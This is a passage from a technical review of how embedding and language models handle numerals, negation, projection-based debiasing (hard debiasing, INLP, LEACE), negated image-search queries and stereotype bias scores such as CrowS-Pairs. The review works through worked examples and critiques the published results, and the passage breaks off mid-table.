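| RoBERTa | 50% | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| MPNet | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 51% | 68% | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 63% | 69% | 70% | 52% |
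| NV-Embed-v2 | 62% | 74% | 67% | 49% |
| Average of all 13 | 56% | 62% | 60% | 50% |

With 1,000 questions, guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%. Most scores for the BERT-type models are therefore indistinguishable from chance, but NV-Embed-v2's 74% is clearly above it. Even the newest models scored at chance level on four-digit numbers.

Accuracy fell as the number of significant digits rose. Deng and colleagues attribute much of this to tokenizers, which are more likely to split long numbers. But spelling the numbers out in words helped only slightly, so splitting cannot be the whole reason. The short formats may also be easier because two different single digits always differ by a fairly large proportion, while two four-digit numbers can be almost equal. Deng and colleagues also say that models interpret 8% and 0.08 differently. Some models did score differently on the two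 formats, but the averages were close (60% and 58%). Comparing scores from separate tests also doesn't show whether a model places "8%" near "0.08".

Models did not consistently do better on numbers that seemed to be frequent in training than on rarer ones. Fin-E5, a version of another tested model with further training on financial text, did not clearly beat the original. Most models did better when the context was removed, leaving only the question "Which number is above 200?" and bare numbers as answers, as the averaging example would suggest.

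Models were much more accurate on "above" questions than on "below" questions. This could happen if they tended to select the larger number whatever the question, which would give high scores on one half of the test, low scores on the other, and an average near 50%. Results on the NevIR negation benchmark showed a similar pattern, in which a model ranked the same document first for two opposite queries.

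### Numbers that a probe can read but a search cannot use

Deng and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the number in an answer from the answer's vector. They report that BERT-type models had the highest probe scores but were worse at retrieval, and conclude that probes are a poor guide to how well a model handles numbers in practice.

The probe scores cannot support the first part of this. They are adjusted $R^2$ values, which correct for the number of inputs to the probe:

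$$R^2_{\text{adj}}=1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test answers and $p$ is the number of entries in each vector. A valid adjusted $R^2$ cannot exceed 1, but the reported values range from 1.01 to 4.98. This happens when $p$ is larger than $n$, because the denominator becomes negative. A higher value can then mean a worse fit.

The test set was 30% of the answers. If that was 300 answers, the reported scores can be converted to ordinary $R^2$. MiniLM had the highest reported score, 4.98 with 384 entries per vector, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of −0.13, worse than predicting the average number every time. e5-mistral-7b-instruct had one of the lowest, 1.01 with 4,096 entries per vector, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.87. By this calculation, numbers were generally easier to recover from the models built on large language models, the opposite of the published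 claim.

The wider conclusion survives in a different form, because e5-mistral-7b-instruct answered only 51.5% of the original questions correctly. A probe can succeed where retrieval fails because retrieval needs more than the number. Suppose an answer's vector is $c+v\,u$, where $c$ represents the context, $v$ is the number and $u$ is a direction along which numbers increase. Ignoring small differences in length, its score for a question $q$ is

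$$q\cdot c+v\,(q\cdot u)$$

$q\cdot u$ must be positive for "above", to favour larger numbers, and negative for "below", to favour smaller ones. Encoding the answer's number perfectly doesn't help if swapping "above" for "below" barely changes the question's vector. Placing similar numbers close together doesn't help either, since 220 and 180 are equally far from 200.

### Minus signs, units and printed figures

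*Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI on bare numbers. For decimals between 0 and 1, a linear model recovered the value from the embedding with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. This figure may be too optimistic, because the paper does not report testing the linear model on numbers left out of the fit, and a linear model with thousands of inputs can fit a small set perfectly.

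Davies and colleagues then looked at the direction along which the vectors varied most. When the numbers were both positive and negative, this direction mainly separated the two signs, and size appeared only in weaker directions. The main direction never accounted for more than 44% of the variation. They regard the rest as noise, though some of it could record digits, which a model needs to tell 3.14 from 3.15. The result on signs is more worrying for practical use, because an embedding organised by sign may place a temperature of −1° closer to −50° than to 1°.

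Adding units does not make embeddings represent values any more clearly. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested whether 24 models gave closer measurements more similar vectors, using lengths, masses, volumes and durations, such as "2 meters" and "7 meters". On average, the models ordered 68% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model reached 75%. Bigger models were not clearly better. Qwen3's embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters all scored between 69% and 70%.

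Two widely used models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both contain a decimal point and end in 5. To test this, Opitz and Michail compared random numbers by value and by the number of edits needed to turn one string into the other. In 19 of the 24 models, embedding similarity followed spelling more closely than value. For pairs of whole numbers, similarity was more strongly associated with shared characters than with value in all 24. Shared words have the same effect on how embeddings represent negation.

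Opitz and Michail also tried to recover the distances between measurements with a linear probe. It raised the rank correlation with the true distances only from 0.33 to 0.36, and they concluded that a badly calibrated cosine was not the problem. Their test differs from the one by Davies and colleagues, in which linear models succeeded, so the results need not conflict. The probe used only the absolute difference at each position of the two vectors. It could weight positions differently, but it could not add them together before comparing the vectors. If a number's size is spread over many positions, as in a direction such as $u$, this probe can miss it.

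Looking up a figure in a long document is a different task because the user wants one exact entry. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested questions whose answer is a single printed number from a named row and column. Embedding search got 12.5% of them right, while the paper's own system, which uses explicit search operations, got 70.8%. The paper attributes embedding search's low score to the thousands of nearly identical numbers that compete in the embedding. But the two systems differ in much more than how they handle numbers, so the gap does not measure the effect of numerals alone.

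### Embeddings made for numbers

One repair is to calculate a numeral's vector from its value. Jiang and colleagues select a small set of typical numbers, or prototypes, from the training text and learn a vector for each. The vector for any other number $n$ is a weighted average of these:

$$e(n)=\sum_{p}\alpha\,\text{sim}(n,p)\,e(p)$$

The similarity is higher for prototypes closer to $n$, and $\alpha$ makes the weights add up to 1. In one version, the similarity is one divided by the distance between $n$ and the prototype on a logarithmic scale. With prototypes at 10 and 1,000, the number 50 gets 65% of its vector from the prototype at 10 and 35% from the one at 1,000. For 60, the shares are 61% and 39%, so 50 and 60 have similar vectors. The same calculation gives a sensible vector to a number that never appeared in training.

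This version scored 68% on Naik and colleagues' strictest test of size, against 12% for word2vec-style training that treated numerals as ordinary words. Similarity scores for other words hardly changed. The method did not improve the match between digits and words. The nearest number word to a digit was the correct one, such as "three" for "3", in only 4% of cases, compared with 7% for the ordinary method.

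Better numeral vectors improve a sentence embedding only a little if the embedding is a plain average of its word vectors, so the numeral also needs more weight. Even if the vectors for "5" and "50" were at right angles, two ten-word sentences that differed only in that numeral would have a cosine similarity of 0.90.

Fujimaki and Kato (2026), in *NumColBERT*, give it more weight in a search model that keeps a separate vector for each token. The underlying model, ColBERT, scores a document by finding the best match for each query token $q_i$ among the document tokens $d_j$ and adding up the results:

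$$S(Q,D)=\sum_i \max_j\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

In a query for companies with revenue above one billion dollars, the number contributes only one or two terms to this sum, and good matches for the other words can easily outweigh it. NumColBERT multiplies the vectors of numerical tokens in the query by a learned factor, which can raise their influence or reduce that of a model number or date. It also adds contrastive training on quantities. The researchers tested it on searches for sentences that meet a numerical condition. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and reward placing relevant sentences near the top of the first ten results:

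| Method | News and finance | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| ColBERT with ordinary training on such queries | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| DeepQuant | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| NumColBERT | 0.59 | 0.50 |

DeepQuant, a rival method, extracts quantities with a separate program and scores them independently of the text, so extraction errors carry over into the ranking.

ColBERT scored 0.30 on the first collection before it had any training on numerical queries. Ordinary training on suitable examples therefore accounted for 0.20 of the improvement, and the parts designed for numbers added another 0.09. Training on the finance queries alone made ColBERT worse at general web search, where a score based on the rank of the first correct passage fell from 0.38 to 0.27. Mixing in general queries brought that score back up to 0.36.

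ColBERT never averages its token vectors, so these gains do not show that a single vector for a whole sentence would improve in the same way. At least some of the gains may also come from better matching of units rather than better representation of size. Fujimaki and Kato tried several versions of the contrastive training, and the one that taught the model only to match units, such as dollars with dollars, did at least as well as those that also used the values.

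## Removing a concept by projection: debiasing and vector negation

Projection removes the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction, whereas most repairs for negation and numerals add something to a model, such as training examples or extra weight for certain tokens. *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) proposed projection for document searches that exclude a topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues used it in 2016 to remove gender from words such as "nurse", and in 2026 researchers used it for image searches such as "a car but no traffic light". The arithmetic is nearly the same in all three cases, but debiasing and exclusion need different results from it.

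### Neutralize and equalize

Bolukbasi and colleagues call their algorithm hard debiasing. It begins by finding the gender direction $g$ from pairs such as "she" and "he". (For a concept that needs more than one direction, the algorithm can use several.) The next step, neutralize, takes every word $w$ that ought to be neutral, removes its part along $g$ and rescales the result to length one:

$$w\leftarrow\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

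This doesn't guarantee that a neutral word is equally close to both members of a gendered pair, because the two may also differ in other ways. Suppose the first coordinate is gender, "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" is (0, 0.8, 0.6), and "babysit" is (0, 0.8, −0.6). "Babysit" has no gender component, but its cosine is 0.64 with "grandmother" and only 0.28 with "grandfather".

The last step, equalize, removes such differences. For a pair with average $\mu$, it computes $\nu=\mu-(\mu\cdot g)\,g$, the average without its gender part, and replaces the two words with

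$$\nu+\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu-\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$$

The square root gives both vectors length one. In the example, $\nu$ is (0, 0.8, 0.3), so the grandparent vectors become (0.52, 0.8, 0.3) and (−0.52, 0.8, 0.3), and each has a cosine of 0.46 with "babysit". Placing the two words on opposite sides of zero matters because "male" and "female" both start on the female side of the gender direction. Rescaling each word's own gender part to reach length one would give them identical vectors.

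Equalizing also deletes differences that some users need, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version, which looks for a linear transformation $T$ of the whole embedding that minimises

$$\lVert (TW)^{\top}(TW)-W^{\top}W\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert (TN)^{\top}(Tg)\rVert^2$$

$W$ holds the vectors of all words, and $N$ holds those of the neutral words. The first term penalises changes in the similarities between words, and the second penalises any gender component left in the neutral words. A very large $\lambda$ gives the same result as neutralizing.

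### What the 2016 results show

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their search for pairs parallel to "she" and "he" after hard debiasing. The share of the top 150 pairs that most crowd workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Soft debiasing reduced stereotypes less. Hard debiasing barely changed scores on general tests of embedding quality, which went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1 on two word similarity tests and stayed at 57.0 on an analogy test.

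The fall in stereotyped pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows from the algebra. If "she" and "he" are an equalized pair, the difference between them lies entirely along $g$. The difference between two neutralized words has no part along $g$, so its cosine with she − he is zero. So no pair of neutralized words can appear on the new list, however stereotyped it is.

Before debiasing, the program completed "he is to doctor as she is to what?" with "nurse", and afterwards with "physician". A neutralized word is equally close to "he" and "she", so among such words the debiased program picks the permitted word nearest to "doctor". Removing the gender component changed the answer, so similarity to "doctor" alone did not produce "nurse". The dispute over the analogy between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" lacks this check.

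The algorithm also changed which occupations lay closest to the "softball" end of the axis between "softball" and "football". "Receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the top five, "infielder" and "major leaguer" entered it, and "bookkeeper" fell from second place to fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this improvement promising.

### "Suit" but not "lawsuit"

In document search, the projection that Widdows proposed defines "a NOT b" as

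$$a\ \text{NOT}\ b=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b$$

If $b$ is the unit-length gender direction, this is the neutralize step before rescaling. Widdows, Kitto and Cohen (2021), in *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to a 1936 paper by Birkhoff and von Neumann on the logic of quantum mechanics. In quantum logic, "not b" covers only what lies at right angles to b, whereas in ordinary logic it covers everything outside b.

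Their example is the word "suit", whose vector mixes two senses because it comes from texts about both courts and clothes. If "lawsuit" and "garment" are at right angles and "suit" is 0.8 × lawsuit + 0.6 × garment, a search for "suit" favours legal documents. Projecting out "lawsuit" and rescaling leaves the vector for "garment", so a purely legal document's score falls from 0.8 to 0 and the score of a document about clothes rises from 0.6 to 1.

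A conventional NOT removes only documents that contain the word "lawsuit". Projection also lowers the scores of documents that use related words. Widdows and colleagues report that, in experiments from 2003, projection reduced the occurrence of synonyms and neighbours of the excluded term by up to 76% compared with the conventional method.

Projection works here because the query's vector contains the unwanted sense. In an image search for cars without traffic lights, however, removing traffic lights from the query does not exclude pictures that contain them.

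### Indifference and exclusion

Suppose the vector for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the vector for "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), with gender as the first coordinate. Their cosine is 0.36 + 0.512, or 0.87. Projecting out gender removes the first coordinate, which leaves both vectors with length 0.8 and a cosine of 0.512/0.64, or 0.80. Gender no longer contributes to the similarity, but the words remain close neighbours because of what else they share.

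For the second calculation, let $a$ and $b$ be at right angles and have length one. Since $a$ has no part along $b$, projecting $b$ out of $a$ changes nothing. The table compares this with subtracting $b$ outright, for documents whose vectors are the rescaled sums of their topics:

| Topics of the document | Score with $b$ projected out | Score with $b$ subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.71 |
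| a and an unrelated topic c | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| a and b | 0.71 | 0 |
| neither a nor b | 0 | 0 |

Projection gives a document that contains the excluded topic $b$ the same score as one that contains the harmless topic $c$. Subtracting $b$ outright lowers the score of a document about $a$ and $b$ to that of a document unrelated to the query.

Both operations produce a query of the form $a-\lambda b$. Before rescaling, a document purely about $b$ scores $a\cdot b-\lambda$ on this query. The topic $b$ therefore raises the document's score if $\lambda$ is smaller than $a\cdot b$, has no effect if the two are equal, as in projection, and lowers the score if $\lambda$ is larger. Debiasing requires the two to be equal, because a larger $\lambda$ would push "nurse" onto the male side, while excluding a topic requires the larger $\lambda$.

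Subtracting more does not always work better, though. In *Orthogonal negation for document re-ranking*, Basile, Caputo and Semeraro re-ordered search results using examples of relevant and non-relevant documents. One method subtracted the average non-relevant document from the average relevant one, and the other used projection. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant document comes first. With 40 documents of each kind, projection scored 0.665, subtraction 0.593 and the original order 0.414.

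A likely reason is that documents ranked highly for the same query resemble each other even when only some of them are relevant, so subtraction removes more of the topic the searcher wanted than projection does. If $a$ and $b$ have a cosine of 0.8, subtracting $b$ from $a$ leaves a query whose cosine with $a$ is only 0.32, while projection leaves one whose cosine with $a$ is 0.60.

The comparison is not entirely even. The system that used projection scored slightly higher even when neither system used non-relevant documents (0.437 against 0.421), and the amount subtracted was fixed, not tuned. The high scores also relied on the test's relevance judgements to pick the non-relevant documents. With only one non-relevant document, the best score was 0.461.

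### What remains after debiasing

The calculation for "nurse" and "receptionist" shows a larger effect than projection has on most words. The average overlap of occupations with the gender direction was only 0.08. If two words each have a gender component of 0.08 and a cosine of 0.50, projecting out gender lowers the cosine to 0.497. Most pairs of words keep nearly the same similarity, so words that shared a stereotype before debiasing still lie close together afterwards. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) base their criticism in *Lipstick on a Pig* on this point.

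Gonen and Goldberg tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues that trains GloVe to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, which users can then delete. They removed words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", then labelled the remaining words as male- or female-biased by their projection onto he − she in the original embedding.

They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 500 most biased words for each gender into two groups without using the gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and used it to predict the labels of the other 4,000. Finally, they calculated the share of each word's nearest neighbours that had been male-biased, and correlated this share with the word's original bias.

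| Test | Original word2vec | Hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy (chance 50%) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy (chance 50%) | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same for professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

"Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests on each of the two debiased embeddings, using first names to represent gender. All six results were still statistically significant, though the weakest had a p-value of 0.047. They conclude that the methods mostly hide bias instead of removing it.

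The experiments show that the original labels remain easy to recover, but it is less clear whether that amounts to remaining gender bias. The words most biased towards women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those most biased towards men included "rookie" and "training camp". A program can separate words about clothing and childcare from words about sport by topic alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted debiasing to preserve such topics, including the associations among fashion words and among football words. A useful control would be to take the words at either end of a direction unrelated to gender, project that direction out and test whether the two groups are still as easy to separate.

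Gonen and Goldberg answer that the distinction may not matter in practice. A program that learns to rank résumés from past decisions could favour men by rewarding words typical of men's résumés, without ever using "he" or "she". Hard debiasing would leave those words grouped together, so the program could still use the grouping. They did not build such a program, so their experiments show that this discrimination is possible but not how often it would happen.

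Gonen and Goldberg expected a third method, adversarial debiasing, to fail in the same way. It trains a second network to predict a word's gender projection from its vector, while the embedding model learns to make that prediction fail. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, repeated the clustering test on an embedding of 1,312 words, trained only on the text of *Metamorphosis*. Accuracy was 99.4% before debiasing, 88.9% after projection and 66% after adversarial debiasing. Kenna did not report whether the adversarially debiased embedding was still useful for anything else. Scrambling the vectors would also have lowered the accuracy, so the result justifies a larger test but does not show that the method works.

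### Erasing what a linear model can read

A single direction may not hold all the information about gender, so *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removes several. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to tell male-biased words from female-biased ones. The classifier multiplies each number in a word's vector by a weight and adds the results, so its weights define a direction. INLP projects that direction out of every vector, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats this until the classifier does no better than chance.

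In the earlier example, INLP might remove the gender coordinate first. If words associated with women also tend to have high values in the second coordinate, the next classifier will use it, and INLP will remove it too. Removing both coordinates separates "nurse" from "receptionist", but it reduces "nurse" to (0, 0, 0). A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions and loses proportionally less. Still, if the second coordinate represented caring for people, INLP would have deleted part of what "nurse" means because that part predicts gender.

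*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) limits this damage. It relies on a theorem that a linear model trained in the usual ways, such as logistic regression, can learn nothing about group membership exactly when the groups have the same average vector. For two groups, it is therefore enough to make the averages equal. Let $\delta$ be the difference between them, $\mu$ the average of all the words and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. LEACE replaces each vector $x$ with

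$$x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction is a linear estimate of which group $x$ belongs to, and LEACE moves $x$ along $\delta$ by that amount. This changes the vectors less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear adjustment that makes the averages equal. LEACE needs one step for two groups, while INLP may need many.

Neither method removes information that a non-linear model can use. Suppose two female-biased words have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two male-biased words have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and logistic regression trained on these words gives each one a probability of one half. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for the female-biased words and −1 for the male-biased ones, which separates the two groups. The classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used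 was non-linear, so it might still detect the bias after all linear information had been erased.

The guarantee also applies only to the words and labels used to fit the method. The vector of a word left out of the fit may still reveal the word's group, and removing gender does not remove race unless the method is also fitted with race labels.

### Projection in image search

The image-search model CLIP tends to return pictures of what a caption excludes. Aggarwal, More and colleagues, in *Seeing what's not there*, correct the caption's vector without retraining the model. A program finds the excluded object, and they project that object's vector out of the caption's and add the vector of a neutral text as an anchor. They found that plain subtraction did not work, which they attribute to CLIP mixing concepts in its vectors. For example, caption vectors may share a large common part, which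 subtraction would remove along with the object.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the correction on pictures from ten categories, using captions such as "This image does not depict a truck" for every category. CLIP matched pictures with the caption that denied their true category 89.8% of the time, about as often as it chose the right affirmative caption. The correction lowered this figure to 10.2%. A model that understood the captions would score close to zero, because it would almost never match a truck with the one caption that is false of it. The researchers take 10.2% as a sign of good understanding because random choice would give 10%, but a model that ignored which category each caption denied would also score about 10%.

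Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, split a caption such as "a dog but not on grass" into a wanted part $e_a$ and an unwanted part $e_n$. They imagine a circular region around each and search with a vector $d$ that points to the middle of the area inside the first region and outside the second:

$$d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_a-\frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_n$$

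Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two parts and $\alpha$ is the angular radius of the regions. One equation in the paper has a plus sign, but its algorithm and the geometry require a minus. If the cosine between $e_a$ and $e_n$ is 0.8 and the regions extend to a cosine of 0.9, the search vector is $1.16\,e_a-0.21\,e_n$.

With this method, CLIP placed a correct image in the top five for 55.1% of queries with an exclusion, up from 47.9%. Queries without an exclusion scored 54.8%. However, simply deleting the exclusion, such as "not on grass", would probably also give a score of about 54.8%, because few pictures in the collection contain both the wanted and the unwanted thing.

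Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, built a test called COCO-Confusion to avoid this problem. For a query such as "a car is present but no traffic light", every picture contains a car, and between a fifth and a half of the pictures also contain a traffic light. Their own method, KTN, projects out the excluded object and then subtracts a separate penalty if the object seems to be in the picture. The scores are mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. A random order would already score at least about 50, because at least half of the pictures are correct:

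| Model | No correction | Projection with anchor | KTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.2 | 73.2 | 82.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 62.1 | 73.8 | 82.4 |
| SigLIP2 SO400M | 61.5 | 78.6 | 87.1 |

*Not Just What's There* (2026) follows a similar plan, identifying the negated concept first and then suppressing the image's match with it.

### Can a single vector reject a concept?

Kim and colleagues explain KTN's advantage by arguing that a single query vector can at best ignore an excluded concept and can never penalise it. Their own first result contradicts the strong form of this claim. Let $\beta$ be the query's component along the excluded concept and $\alpha$ the picture's. If two pictures differ only in whether they contain the concept, their scores differ by

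$$s(\text{without})-s(\text{with})=-\alpha\,\beta$$

Since $\alpha$ is positive, the picture without the concept ranks higher whenever $\beta$ is negative. A single vector with a negative $\beta$ therefore rejects the concept, as the query $a-b$ did in the table of documents.

They prove a narrower claim, that training which only pulls captions towards matching images does not favour a negative $\beta$, because none of those images contain the excluded thing. The theorem does not cover the other part of contrastive training, which pushes captions away from wrong images. They argue separately that contrastive training would teach only a general response to words like "without", but this argument assumes that a caption's vector is roughly the sum of its word vectors. In these models, context changes the word vectors. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found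 a direction inside CLIP's text encoder that separates negated captions from ordinary ones, most clearly in the middle layers, and steered captions along it.

They also claim that correcting a finished query can only bring $\beta$ to zero. This holds for exact projection, but their formula for earlier methods multiplies the removed part by an adjustable factor $\lambda$, which leaves a component of $(1-\lambda)\beta$. They ran the rival method with $\lambda=1.9$, so a positive $\beta$ became $-0.9\beta$ before they added the anchor. Their theorem therefore cannot explain why that method scored lower than KTN.

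Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues offer a different proof that one vector cannot represent "not a cat". They suppose that a vector $n$ gives every cat picture a score of at most $\beta$ (here a threshold) and every other picture at least $\beta+\delta$, with $\delta$ positive. If $m$ of the other pictures are unrelated to one another, their vectors are nearly at right angles, and it follows that

$$\beta+\delta\le\frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

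As $m$ grows, $\beta+\delta$ cannot stay above zero. The paper treats this as a contradiction, but it is not one if $\beta$ is negative. Suppose cat pictures have cosines of at least 0.3 with the vector for "cat" and all other pictures have at most 0.2. Reversing that vector gives cats at most −0.3 and everything else at least −0.2, so a threshold still separates them with $\delta=0.1$. The paper's own method also searches with a single vector and relies on such a threshold existing. The proof shows only that one vector cannot give every picture without a cat a high positive score, and ranking doesn't require that.

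Even KTN comes close to using one vector. When a query has one wanted object, with vector $e_+$, and one excluded object, with vector $e_-$, part of the penalty is constant. The rest depends on the picture's vector $f$ only through its dot product with $e_--e_+$:

$$\text{penalty}=w\,\sigma\big(50\,f\cdot(e_--e_+)\big)+\text{constant}$$

The function $\sigma$ is nearly a straight line with slope 1/4 around zero. Kim and colleagues set $w$ to 0.1 for a collection of 100 pictures, so near zero the penalty has almost the same effect as adding $1.25\,(e_+-e_-)$ to the query. Once the two similarities differ by more than a few hundredths, the curve flattens and this approximation no longer holds. Kim and colleagues do not test this single vector on COCO-Confusion, which would show how much of KTN's gain comes from the curve and how much from subtracting the excluded object.

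A single query vector can penalise a concept but can't strictly exclude it. Suppose one picture scores 0.9 for "car" and 0.3 for "traffic light", and another scores 0.5 for "car" and 0 for "traffic light". The query car − traffic light gives the first picture 0.6 and the second 0.5, so the picture with the traffic light ranks higher. Doubling the weight of the subtraction reverses the order, but a picture with a more prominent car or a fainter traffic light could still rank above the second picture. Strict exclusion requires a separate decision about whether each picture contains a traffic light.

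## What happens to a bias score when a sentence is negated or a noun made plural

Changing the text while keeping the model fixed tests the bias score itself, whereas debiasing changes the model's vectors and checks whether the score falls. A score that measures how strongly a model favours a stereotype should fall when the text denies the stereotype, as when "women are weak" becomes "women are not weak". It should stay steady when an edit doesn't affect the stereotype, as when "surgeon" becomes "surgeons".

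Both expectations have exceptions. People usually deny a claim only when somebody believes it, so "women are not weak" suggests that somebody thinks they are weak, and writers have less reason to say the same of men. Because of this stereotype, a model trained on their text may associate the denial more strongly with women. A plural can also change the meaning, since "surgeons" often refers to surgeons in general and "the surgeon" usually refers to one person.

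### Negating the CrowS-Pairs sentences

Nangia and colleagues published CrowS-Pairs in 2020 to test masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, as BERT does. Crowd workers wrote a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, such as "Women don't know how to drive", and then changed the group to get "Men don't know how to drive". The program hides each word that the two sentences share, one at a time, and records the probability that the model gives it. If $U$ is the set of shared words, the score of the pair is

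$$cs=\sum_{u\in U}\Big[\log P(u\mid\text{rest of the sentence about women})-\log P(u\mid\text{rest of the sentence about men})\Big]$$

A positive score means that the shared words are more probable in the sentence about women. The published bias score is the percentage of pairs with a positive score, and 50% counts as unbiased. The scores are based on probabilities from a language model, not distances between embeddings.

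Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, reversed the stereotype in some of the gender pairs and scored them again with RoBERTa, a model of the BERT type. For 66 pairs they added or removed a negation, or swapped a word for a clear opposite such as "never" for "always". "Women don't know how to drive" became "Women know how to drive". For 65 pairs they changed an important word instead, so that the women didn't know how to cook. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

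| Edit | Mean score before | Mean score after | Correlation between the pairs' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.32 ± 0.33 | 0.28 ± 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Changed word | 0.26 ± 0.38 | 0.03 ± 0.40 | 0.76 |

The intervals are too wide to establish an average bias across the 66 pairs, even before negation. The change can be estimated more precisely than either mean because the same pairs are scored before and after negation, and their two scores are correlated. The published figures imply a change of −0.04, give or take about 0.18. Negation may have removed a good part of the average score, but it did not reverse it, which would have required a fall of 0.64. The correlation is stronger evidence that something other than the stereotype was driving the scores, since pairs that favoured the sentence about women before the edit mostly still did so afterwards.

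One likely cause is that the formula adds up a score for every shared word, and most of those words have nothing to do with the stereotype. Pikuliak and colleagues give the example of a model that gives "always" a high probability after "men are", whatever follows. They also tried scoring only the word that carries the stereotype, using StereoSet, a similar test whose paired sentences differ in a single word, such as "soft" or "determined". The correlation between the stereotyped pairs and their reversed versions fell from 0.52 to 0.14, and the mean changed sign, from 0.09 to −0.10. So the scoring formula causes some of the failure. They did not try single-word scoring on the negated pairs, which are not built around a single word, and it did not lower the correlation in a Slovak dataset.

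A score based on averaged word vectors would do worse. Adding the vector for "not" to both sentences of a pair does not change the difference between their sums, which is still women − men. Comparing the pair with any third text therefore gives the same result whether or not the sentences are negated, apart from a small effect of sentence length.

### Four sentences instead of two

Pikuliak and colleagues propose changing both the group and the trait. They take the score for "girls are soft" against "girls are determined" and subtract the score for the same two sentences about boys. This removes any general preference for the word "soft". The correction matters because RoBERTa chose the stereotyped word in 71% of StereoSet's gender items, and still chose the same word in 64% after the researchers swapped the genders.

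With the subtraction, the mean for gender was 0.18 ± 0.065, so the model links the traits with the expected gender. The means for race and profession were also clearly positive. But the new score and the CrowS-Pairs score showed bias in the same direction for only 59% of the gender items. Pikuliak and colleagues also doubt that 50% is the right target, since we would not consider a person unbiased if they endorsed the stereotype half the time.

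### "Men" in a statement and in its denial

In *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages*, BehnamGhader and Milios (2022) tested three BERT models, one each for English, Greek and Persian. They filled a gap in a sentence with "men" or "women", estimated the probability of each complete sentence, and scaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. For "It's better for scientists to be ___", "men" had a scaled probability of 0.75 in English, 0.95 in Greek and 0.60 in Persian.

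The models also gave a higher probability to "men" when the researchers negated a sentence of this kind, and negation seemed to affect the Greek and Persian models even less than the English one. BehnamGhader and Milios conclude that the models' predictions were contradictory, because negation should have reversed the probabilities at least to some extent.

That conclusion fits what is known about negation in models of this age, but the test cannot establish it. People have more reason to deny that it is better for scientists to be men than to deny the same about women, because the first is a prejudice people have actually expressed and almost nobody has expressed the second. A model that processed "not" correctly could therefore still give "men" the higher probability, because its task is to predict what people write. As with CrowS-Pairs, the result shows that the score cannot be used to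 distinguish a stereotype from its denial, whether the cause is the model or the way people talk.

### Opposites in newer language models

In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on nine newer language models, including versions of Llama 3 and GPT-OSS-20B. In each of four languages, they paired between 158 and 194 stereotypes with opposites, such as "good at math" with "bad at math". They avoided plain negation where they could because language models handle it poorly, so their results concern opposites more than the word "not".

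Depending on the model and language, between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes gave contradictory results, with the model linking the same group to both the trait and its opposite. In one example, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave these average log-probabilities per token:

| | "good at math" | "bad at math" |
|---|---|---|
| after "Boys are" | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| after "Girls are" | −2.82 | −2.78 |

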